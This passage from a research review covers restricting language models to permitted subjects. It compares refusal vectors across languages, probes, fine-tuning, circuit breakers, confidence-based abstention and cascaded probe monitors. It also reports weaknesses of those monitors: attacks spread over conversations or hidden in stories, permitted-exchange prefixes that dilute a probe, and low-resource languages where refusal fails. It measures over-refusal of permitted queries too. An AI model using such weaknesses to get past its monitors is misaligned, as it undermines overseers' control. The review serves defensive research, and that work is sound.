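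*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) covers far more languages. It includes classifiers for seven broad topics, built partly on frozen hidden states from mBERT, a small multilingual model. The dataset has the same sentences in 194 languages. This directly tests whether a topic detector transfers between languages, but it can't test refusal because mBERT doesn't write answers.

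*OffTopicEval* is the closest test of refusals by subject. It defines the permitted subject in a system prompt, and Lei and colleagues ran it in English, Chinese and Hindi. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Permitted queries accepted: English / Chinese / Hindi | Off-topic queries refused: English / Chinese / Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 / 99.1 / 97.6 | 99.3 / 99.0 / 99.2 |
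| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 99.2 / 98.6 | 69.7 / 55.3 / 54.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 / 79.2 / 71.1 | 94.2 / 50.5 / 63.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 / 70.6 / 49.0 | 99.9 / 99.7 / 99.7 |

Qwen's boundary held in all three languages. Gemma refused far fewer off-topic queries in Chinese than in English, and Mistral refused half of the permitted queries in Hindi. Changing the language can therefore cause too few refusals or too many, depending on the model.

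Lei and colleagues also disguised off-topic queries as permitted ones. Qwen refused 28.7% of these in English but 61.6% in Hindi. They wrote the disguises in English and then translated them, which may have made them less convincing in Hindi.

Studies of political subjects also find that refusals depend on the prompt's language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models usually refused openly in English, but in Chinese they often failed to comply without openly refusing. Counting stock refusal phrases could therefore make a ban look weaker in Chinese than in English. Neither result shows whether the models' internal regions differ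 between languages.

### Whether the refusal vector transfers

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) makes the strongest claim of transfer. Its dataset, PolyRefuse, contains harmful and harmless prompts translated into 13 languages. The paper calls a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. The refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, and a direction from any safety-aligned language tested affected refusals in all the others.

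Adding a vector derived from English, German or Thai made three models refuse nearly all harmful requests in most languages. Gemma 2 9B is a weak test because it already answered fewer than 8% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba. Outside Yoruba, the other two models initially answered up to 29% of them, and the vectors reduced that rate to nearly zero in most languages. In Yoruba, the English vector reduced the share of harmful requests Gemma answered from 58% to only 28%.

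Yoruba was the only language in the study with very little training data. In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*). The table shows the effect of adding the English refusal vector. The last column gives the silhouette score for harmful and harmless prompts, which was 0.356 in English.

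| Language | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | With English vector | Share of answered requests that became refusals | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% | 96% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% | 53% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% | 53% | 0.065 |

Ivanova concludes that transfer varies by degree. The English vector worked almost perfectly in Belarusian and about half the time in Bashkir and Tajik, much as it did in Yoruba in the earlier study. Vectors from the other languages transferred less evenly. The Belarusian vector affected refusals in most languages nearly as much as the English one did, but the Bashkir and Tajik vectors had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

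One possible reason is that the original procedure discards harmful prompts that the model shows no tendency to refuse. In a language where the model refuses only 8% of harmful prompts, few good examples may remain. The choice of layer may also matter. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Bashkir directions from layers 35 to 40 matched it better, while for Tajik the best match was at layers 20 to 25. A detector or vector fixed at one layer could miss a signal that appears at a different layer in another language.

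The replication covers one model and three languages. The prompts are machine translations that Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident about the Bashkir translations. Still, an operator has good reason to build the refusal vector from English, or another language in which the model refuses reliably, and then test it in each language that users write in.

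Methods that enforce the boundary by changing the model's weights may transfer less well across languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning in one language mostly affected that language, with partial transfer between similar ones such as English and French. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes earlier results on multilingual unlearning as incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

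### Whether the detector transfers

The refusal vector can help only if the detector flags the query. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested a harmfulness detector in 23 languages. The three models they studied refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of web text but only 43.9% in six languages with little: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They took a harmfulness direction from ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. They concluded that the models mostly represent the harm but fail to refuse.

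The harmless prompts in that test were obviously harmless. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (September 2026), Balani and Panda showed how much this matters. They trained one English probe on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and another on XSTest, a dataset of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. They applied each probe to translations of its own test prompts. The table gives the AUROC.

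| Language | Ordinary instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | Similar wording, Qwen2.5 7B | Similar wording, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

With ordinary instructions, transfer looks almost perfect in every language tested. With similar wording, the probe is still excellent in French but barely better than guessing in Amharic. A ban on rivers is closer to the second test, because oceans and lakes are so closely related to rivers.

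Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop in AUROC. When Balani and Panda translated the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts back into English, the results matched the originals about equally well. Yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Qwen splits Telugu into about eight tokens for each English word, which may weaken the signal at the last token. But it splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, and the AUROC fell much less in Hindi than in Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations.

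The probes also differed in more than their harmless prompts, since each had its own training data and layer. In Qwen, the layer was 13 for ordinary instructions and 23 for similar wording. Some of the drop could come from using the later layer, where languages may share less. Even so, an operator can't assume that a detector works in Swahili just because it separates river questions from cookery questions in that language.

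### Recognition that doesn't lead to refusal

A model can recognise harm without refusing, as the earlier comparison of harmfulness and refusal directions showed. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this failure in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected literal translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote them to suit local culture. For each language, the researchers computed the difference $r_\ell$ between the average hidden states of harmful and safe prompts, and measured how much of the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$ it retained:

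$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}=\cos(r_{\text{en}},r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

The result was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 0.59 times as long as the English one.

A detector could still work when the percentage is low. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 10 apart along the English direction in English but only 1 apart in Swahili. If the Swahili scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUROC is still about 0.99, although the English threshold might be useless. A negative percentage is worse because it means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, as they did for Amharic in Llama (−7.4%).

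That is hard to reconcile with the good separation that Aziz and colleagues found in Amharic. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages pooled together, not from English alone. The disagreement suggests that transfer in such languages depends heavily on these choices.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that the literal and localised prompts gave nearly identical directions, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But they computed both directions by subtracting the same average of safe prompts, which by itself raises the cosine, as in the comparison of eleven refusal directions. The high cosines show that the models treat the two versions alike, but they don't show that the models detect the harm in either.

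Mistral's reply to one harmful request is more persuasive evidence, because it complied in coherent Swahili and so evidently understood what the user wanted. Across all the models and languages, the average probability of a standard refusal phrase was about 1%. This low figure could partly reflect poor language skills instead of a failure to refuse, because the models also repeated themselves, switched languages and garbled Amharic script. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and they tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

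### A threshold for each language

Aziz and colleagues found a pattern close to the offset example. In languages with little web text, harmful prompts scored lower on the harmfulness direction, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Resetting the threshold with just one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved the detector, and it worked better than computing a new direction from so few examples.

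They then used a detector built on ten directions to steer the models. The system added the harmfulness direction when the detector flagged a prompt, and otherwise removed that direction to reduce wrongful refusals. They compared this system with CAST in the six languages with the least web text. The table gives average percentages over three models.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
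|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.9 | 9.8 | 34.1 |
| CAST, with 32 local examples per class | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| New detector, threshold from well-resourced languages | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| New detector, with 32 local examples per class | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

CAST raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by about the same amount, so it did not make the models more selective. The new detector did much better, but with Llama it needed local examples. With a threshold taken from the well-resourced languages, the gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 26.6 points without steering to 19.0. With 32 local examples per class, the gap rose to 41.5 points.

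The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the detector missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. In Qwen, the detector caught 68% of such prompts, but the model answered them despite the added direction. A better threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures but few of Qwen's.

Steering strength may need adjusting too. Aziz and colleagues found that languages with less web text needed a larger multiple of the direction to reach their highest refusal rate, which could explain part of the weak effect in Bashkir and Tajik. However, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of steering the tone of text in 11 languages, found that directions from well-resourced languages could be too large for the more compact representations of other languages and make the output break down.

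A threshold can also fail without any change of language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another English dataset. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026), a detector used a separate text encoder to compare prompts with stored English examples, and applied a single threshold set in English. The kind of prompt affected its detection rate far more than the language did. It caught 78.5% to 91.9% of attacks on one benchmark, depending on the language, but only 3.3% to 6.4% on another.

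A few examples may be enough to correct a large shift, but they are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. By the earlier calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires at least 59 neighbouring questions. If 20 languages have separate thresholds, that means at least 1,180 questions about oceans and lakes.

### Unsolvable problems in three languages

Unsolvable problems provide a different test, because the model should decline them whatever their subject. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants into French and Greek. They trained probes on hidden states from six models' written reasoning to predict whether a problem was solvable.

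A single probe trained on all the available languages matched or outperformed a separate probe for each. This suggests that the languages share much of the signal. But because the shared probe was trained on every language, the result doesn't show that a probe trained only on English would work in Greek.

Two of the models were versions of Llama adapted to Greek and French. When the prompt allowed the models to say that a problem was unsolvable, each adapted model abstained more often in its own language, correctly declining more unsolvable problems and wrongly declining more solvable ones. The researchers suggest that the adaptation lowered the threshold for abstaining in that language. The internal signal was not stronger there than in English, and for the Greek model, the probe's AUROC was 0.079 higher in English than in Greek. Adapting a chatbot to a new market could therefore change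 how often it abstains there, and the operator would need to measure again how often it fails to abstain when it should and abstains when it shouldn't.

### Aligning the languages

If the differences between languages follow a regular pattern, the system can correct for them before it applies the detector. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, using questions with true and false premises, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?" In the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer. Transfer was worst in the early layers and best in the middle to upper ones.

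They compared two corrections, neither of which retrains the model:

$$h'=h+(\mu_{\text{en}}-\mu_{\text{km}})\qquad\qquad h'=hW$$

The first method shifts Khmer hidden states so that their average matches the English one, which has the same effect as centring both languages. The second multiplies each Khmer hidden state, written as a row, by a matrix $W$, chosen to bring the training questions in Khmer as close as possible, in squared distance, to the same questions in English. On average over eight languages, the shift greatly improved transfer, and with the matrix, transferred probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the target language.

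The improvement from the matrix suggests that the difference between languages is more than a constant offset. Suppose river questions differ from others by (4, 0) in English but by (0, 4) in Khmer. After centring, all the Khmer questions still score 0 on the English direction. A matrix that turns (0, 4) into (4, 0) lets that direction separate the Khmer river questions from the others.

In Qwen2.5 14B, the best result for Khmer, 88.2%, came from a probe trained on Malay, and the best for Thai, 88.3%, came from one trained on Chinese. Each beat the probe trained on the target language itself. However, the researchers picked the best combination of layer and source language, so results on new questions may be slightly lower. A working system would also need to identify the language of each query, and a question that mixes two languages might not suit either correction.

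*OMNIGUARD* (2025) avoids the correction by finding the internal representations that are already most alike across languages and training a harm classifier on them. This may suit an operator who has no parallel questions in users' languages.

The matrix is more attractive for a system that bars many subjects, because fitting it requires translated questions but no category labels, so an operator could compute one matrix per language and use it with every English detector. Xiao and colleagues tested it on false premises. A river detector would be a harder test, because the matrix would have to preserve the small differences between questions about rivers and questions about lakes. Fitting it to translated questions about both would be a sensible start.

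## Comparison with prompts, fine-tuning and output-based abstention

An operator who wants to bar questions about rivers can put the rule in the system prompt, train it into the weights, or check either the hidden states or the answer. A system prompt adds the rule to the model's input, but nothing outside the model checks whether the reply obeys it. Fine-tuning removes the need for an instruction, but it gives the operator no score to inspect and no threshold to adjust. A detector on hidden states gives a score before the first word of the answer, so it can't take the answer's content into account. A judge that reads the answer can consider its content, but has to wait until there is some text. Token probabilities are also available only once the model starts answering, and they measure how predictable the words are, regardless of subject.

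### Six methods on the same tasks

In October 2024, Yunis and colleagues compared six ways of limiting a model to permitted tasks. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions, and grouped the tasks into categories such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and program execution (working out the result of a described function). In most experiments they trained on 2,048 queries to accept and 2,048 to reject, then tested on 256 new queries per category.

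The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods also used this prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give correct answers to permitted queries and the fixed refusal to the rest. Direct preference optimisation trained it to prefer the answer for permitted queries and the refusal for the others. The researchers also tried circuit breakers, which push the hidden states of rejected queries away from their original direction, both alone and after supervised fine-tuning.

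The remaining method was a probe that uses every layer. At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens except the first and scaled the average to length 1, so that layers with longer hidden states would not outweigh the others. They then joined the results end to end:

$$z=\left[\frac{\bar h_1}{\lVert\bar h_1\rVert},\ \frac{\bar h_2}{\lVert\bar h_2\rVert},\ \ldots,\ \frac{\bar h_L}{\lVert\bar h_L\rVert}\right]$$

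where $\bar h_l$ is the average at layer $l$ and $L$ is the number of layers. A small neural network, 256 units wide, turns $z$ into a decision to accept or reject, and the language model stays fixed. In Mistral 7B, $z$ has about 131,000 numbers, so the network has roughly 34 million weights, while a single direction in that model has 4,096.

The fullest comparison used Mistral 7B in two settings. In the text setting, the model was allowed to classify and generate text, and the training examples of queries to reject were program execution and mathematical word problems. The maths setting swapped the permitted and rejected tasks. The table gives the percentage of queries that each method rejected. Off-task queries are "known" if their kind appeared in training and "new" otherwise.

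| Method | Text: permitted | Text: known off-task | Text: new off-task | Maths: permitted | Maths: known off-task | Maths: new off-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
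| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |

In the text setting, the probe rejected the most new off-task queries but also the most permitted ones. It still separated the two better than circuit breakers or supervised fine-tuning did, as measured by adding the percentage of permitted queries answered to the percentage of new off-task queries rejected. Refusing queries at random would score 100, however many were refused. The probe scored 172 in the text setting and 189 in the maths setting, compared with 169 and 180 for circuit breakers and 127 and 152 for supervised fine-tuning.

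Some operators, such as a shop's help desk, might well still prefer the fine-tuned model. Suppose users send 1,000 permitted queries and 100 new off-task ones. At the rates for the text setting, the probe wrongly rejects 190 permitted queries and lets 9 off-task ones through, while the fine-tuned model rejects 10 and lets 72 through.

The probe's 19% could probably be reduced, because Yunis and colleagues used its yes-or-no decision without adjusting a threshold. They also report a spread of 21 points around the 19%, which suggests that a few permitted tasks account for most of the mistakes. More examples of those tasks might help.

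The way the researchers counted rejections also slightly favours the probe. For the other methods, they counted a reply as a rejection if it had words such as "cannot" at the start or, for circuit breakers, if it contained repeated text. For the probe, they counted its own decision as the rejection. This is fair for a system that prints a fixed message when the probe rejects a query, but a system that uses steering can detect a query it should refuse and still fail to refuse it.

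Fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers, so it also raised the average score on the permitted text tasks from 0.25 to 0.46. These rates don't measure that improvement, which a probe can't provide because it leaves the answers unchanged. The weak results for system prompts are partly due to the age of the models tested, since Qwen-3 235B later kept to its assigned purpose almost perfectly with only a prompt.

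### Which queries to reject in training

Supervised fine-tuning did worst on new off-task queries when the rejected queries in training were all mathematics or program execution, and better when they covered six kinds of text task. Yunis and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly by permitting only sentiment analysis and adding more kinds of rejected query while keeping the total at 2,048. Fine-tuning improved greatly as the variety grew. Circuit breakers did relatively well with few kinds of rejected query. The probe did well throughout, though it sometimes rejected permitted queries.

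Fine-tuning seems to teach a model to refuse queries that resemble the training rejections, and few others. This would also explain why fine-tuned models refused more neighbouring questions than steered ones in SELECT. An ocean question closely resembles the river questions the model learned to refuse, but a request for a sandwich recipe doesn't resemble a mathematical problem.

The researchers also tested a narrower task, permitting only news summaries and treating other kinds of summary as off-task. When the training examples to be rejected included other summaries, every trained method learned to reject them. When those examples came only from unrelated tasks, circuit breakers and the probe still rejected most other summaries, but supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation did not. Only the probe rejected any of the permitted news summaries.

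Training only on near misses caused the opposite problem. When the only rejected examples were other summaries, circuit breakers did very poorly on unrelated requests, while preference optimisation did quite well. But circuit breakers were among the best methods in the same test with sentiment analysis, so the choice of method matters less here than the choice of examples. An operator who wants a chatbot to discuss only rivers should include both questions about lakes and requests for recipes among the rejected training examples.

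Most methods needed little data, sometimes only 128 queries, and the amount of data affected the probe least. The probe did poorly in the smallest Llama models, which have shorter hidden states. Circuit breakers were much harder to tune than the other methods because a small change in the number of training steps could sharply alter the results. Yunis and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless the available rejections lack variety.

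The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning held up poorly against adversarial prompts, while circuit breakers and the probe held up better. One attack put a permitted exchange before an off-task request. When the permitted task was sentiment analysis, this attack made the probe less effective on new off-task queries. The probe averages over the whole conversation, so the permitted exchange probably diluted the signal from the off-task request.

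### Refusing database queries before writing them

Companies use language models to turn questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. If a user asks for something the database doesn't contain, the model may still write SQL that runs and returns a plausible but wrong figure. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that flags unanswerable questions before the model writes any SQL.

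The detector must read every token's hidden state at one middle layer because a description of the database takes up most of the prompt, while the sign that a question is unanswerable may be a single missing column. If 5 tokens in 1,000 carry that sign, averaging all the hidden states makes it 200 times weaker. The detector is therefore a small transformer of 19 million parameters, with an added gate that learns to suppress irrelevant tokens. On the TriageSQL dataset, it reached an F1 score of 87.1%, compared with 70.4% for a linear probe.

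The table compares it with two output-based methods and with SAPLMA, an earlier hidden-state probe. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much they disagree. In self-evaluation, the model estimates whether its answer is correct. F1 scores are percentages averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Time per query, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 69.3 | 70.0 | 520 ms |
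| Self-evaluation | 68.2 | 68.0 | 53 ms |
| SAPLMA | 82.9 | 84.6 | 53 ms |
| LatentRefusal | 88.5 | 88.8 | 54 ms |

The detector accounts for about 2 of the 54 milliseconds. The rest is the pass through the language model, which is needed anyway if the model is going to answer. The paper's text gives 740 milliseconds for semantic entropy, while its table implies 520. By either figure, sampling takes at least nine times as long as the full 54 milliseconds.

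The gap in accuracy is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples from each dataset, but used such examples only to tune a threshold for the output-based methods. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using hidden states from the benefit of training. They also measured disagreement by comparing the form of the SQL instead of its meaning, because running doubtful code would defeat the purpose. Two queries that do the same thing in different ways would count as disagreement, so semantic entropy may look worse than it is.

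A detector can also have a high F1 despite a high error rate. On TriageSQL, the detector's precision was 77.2%, its recall 99.8% and its accuracy 85.0%. These figures are consistent only if about half of the test questions were unanswerable. In that case, refusing every question would give an F1 of about 67%, and semantic entropy scored no higher. The same figures imply that the detector refused about 30% of the answerable questions. (If the paper counts answerable questions as the positives, the detector instead answered about 30% of the unanswerable ones.) A company could change the threshold, but this setting would frustrate many of its users.

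DeepSeek-Chat, a larger model, averaged 83.2% with a plain prompt. It came within about 2 points of the detector on two of the datasets but fell behind on ambiguous questions and on TriageSQL. The detector can run on a local 8-billion-parameter model, which matters to the banks Ren and colleagues have in mind. It must be retrained for each kind of deployment, but this takes only about 300 examples and ten minutes on one GPU.

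### One direction for several datasets

A simpler detector may need less retraining. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied questions about a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They computed the difference between the average hidden states of unanswerable and answerable questions at many layers and token positions, which gave many candidate directions. To choose one, they added each candidate to the hidden states and measured its effect on abstention:

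$$\psi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $K$ is the number of test questions used to choose the direction, and $p_i$ is the probability that the reply to question $i$ starts with the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the direction with the highest $\psi$ and used it as a detector, scoring each new question by its projection onto that direction.

A logistic regression classifier did slightly better than the direction on the dataset used to find the direction, with an average F1 of 86.5% compared with 83.7% in Llama 3 8B. On other datasets, the classifier's recall for unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. Both methods did better than prompting the model to abstain when the passage lacked the answer.

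Choosing the direction by its effect on behaviour may have helped it transfer, because a feature specific to one dataset, such as the length of its passages, would do little to make the model abstain. But the classifier also differs in how its weights are fitted, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Much of the remaining loss came from the threshold. On SelfAware, directions from the passage datasets gave F1 scores of 46% to 57% with their original thresholds and 71% to 79% with thresholds reset on SelfAware. This matches the earlier evidence from other languages, where the scores still separated the two classes but around a different value.

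The direction detected unanswerable questions well, but adding it caused abstention indiscriminately. At full strength, it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Lavi and colleagues show again why steering needs a gate, even when the direction carries the right information.

### Confidence and answerability

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) trained classifiers in the same way on output probabilities and hidden states, which removes the main weakness of the database comparison. Wagner asked five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters up to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them unanswerable. For each question, he recorded the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the uncertainty of its first token, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt. He then fitted logistic regressions to predict whether the answer was correct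 and whether the question was answerable. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models.

| Information used | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

For example, Gemma 2 2B's average confidence, on a standardised scale, was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold would therefore treat wrong answers and unanswerable questions almost alike. The average hidden-state scores for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, which separates the unanswerable questions but hardly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

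Wagner points out that the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 exaggerate what the hidden states add, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions use different words from its answerable ones. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.87. He therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from an online forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Word counts scored only 0.59 on CREPE, and output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Hidden states scored higher, between 0.69 and 0.78, but a detector based on them would still make many mistakes.

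Output-based abstention also includes asking the model directly about a query. On SelfAware, the question "can you correctly answer this question" gave an AUROC of 0.88 in Gemma and 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B, but at most 0.66 in the Qwen models. On CREPE, no direct question scored above 0.67. Wagner did not test semantic entropy. Larger models may also be better at judging the questions they are asked.

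He also combined a probe with a prompt. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the CREPE questions that contained one, but also to 57% of those that didn't. When he added the instruction only to the 35% of questions that a probe selected, the rates were 42% and 14%. When he added it to a random 35% instead, they were 26% and 20%.

By Wagner's own rates, the probe raised the share of these objections that were justified from 56% to 75% when sound and false questions were equally common. If a quarter of the questions were false, as in the forum data, the share would rise from 30% to 50%. Both gains are useful, but smaller than the rough tripling of precision he reports. An operator who wants to refuse questions about rivers could use the same design, adding a refusal instruction only when the detector flags a query, provided that the model follows such instructions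 reliably.

Wagner's final system answers only if both scores are high enough:

$$s_A\ge\tau_A\quad\text{and}\quad s_C\ge\tau_C$$

where $s_A$ is the answerability score, $s_C$ is the confidence, and each has its own threshold. The aim was to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions that the model would get wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, this rule kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a confidence threshold alone. However, there were only 16 correct answers in that test, so the difference is seven questions.

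A ban on rivers could use the same rule with a river detector in place of the answerability score. The detector would block all answers about rivers, and the confidence threshold would block doubtful answers about other subjects, such as oceans. None of these experiments barred a subject, but a ban resembles answerability because both depend on the question rather than on how well the model can answer it.

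### When confidence drives abstention

The case for using output confidence is stronger when a model should abstain because it is unsure of its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in its original choice predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor they measured. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

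The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting a direction computed from questions that the model answered with high and low confidence. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steering lowered its confidence, and 7.0% when steering raised it. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how much confidence the model required before answering.

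The steering shows that something inside the model controls both confidence and abstention, but the split between the two causes is less certain. The researchers sorted the questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the abstention option, so the direction and their measure of changed confidence both partly reflect a tendency to choose abstention. Part of the 67% may reflect only that tendency.

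Stated confidence, the models' verbal rating of their earlier answer, also helped predict abstention in all four models, even though it was a worse guide to whether the answer was correct. In Gemma, hidden states just before the answer predicted both kinds of confidence, and neither kind added much to them. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both partly reflect a richer internal state. This is a reason to read the hidden states even when the model's uncertainty is the only concern.

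Abstention that tracks confidence can still withhold many correct answers. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of the factual questions it had earlier answered incorrectly, but also on 65.1% of those it had answered correctly. For Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 16.9% and 14.1%.

These findings fit with Wagner's, because every question that Kumaran and colleagues asked had a correct answer among the options. They didn't test confidence on questions that the model shouldn't answer at all. Their results support using confidence to catch likely errors, but not to enforce a ban on a subject.

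### Probes as a first filter

Running a judge on every query could double the cost of a chatbot if the judge is as capable as the chatbot, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. In Google DeepMind's tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, a probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Plain attack requests missed |
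|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 16.0 |

The probe made fewer mistakes than Flash on harmless security questions, the near misses in this task, but more on ordinary requests. It also missed about twice as many of the attacks spread over a conversation or hidden in a story.

Combining a probe with a language model costs far less than sending every query to the language model. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends the remaining queries to the language model. With Flash handling about 8% of queries, the overall error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. One combination reportedly beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, though.

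Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In a December 2025 test on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where the system's decisions did not affect users, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. An operator using only the probe at the same threshold would have refused everything it flagged. Raising the threshold would reduce refusals, but the probe would miss more harmful exchanges.

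Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation. In an earlier comparison by Anthropic, a separate classifier added about 25%, and a method that retrained part of the model detected slightly more while adding only one layer's worth of computation. Keeping the overhead this low requires software that gives the probe access to the hidden states as the model computes them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* notes that checking every token is practical only when the probe is part of the system that runs the model.

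Refusal rates might not be as low for a ban on rivers, because near misses could be a much larger share of the traffic. If so, the probe would send more queries to the second stage, which would probably make more mistakes.

### Cost, access and changing the rule

The table compares the practical demands of each method for an operator who wants to bar a subject.

| Method | Extra work per query | Access needed | To bar another subject | What the user reads |
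|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A slightly longer prompt | Text | Edit the prompt | The model's wording |
| Fine-tuning | None | Weights, or a provider's training service | Train again | The refusal learned in training |
| Probe and fixed message | A few milliseconds at most | Hidden states | Fit another probe | The operator's wording |
| Conditional steering | A few vector operations | Hidden states, with the ability to change them | Extract another condition vector | The model's wording, sometimes with the wrong reason |
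| Disagreement between sampled answers | Several complete answers | Text | Not possible, because it measures doubt | The operator's wording, after a delay |
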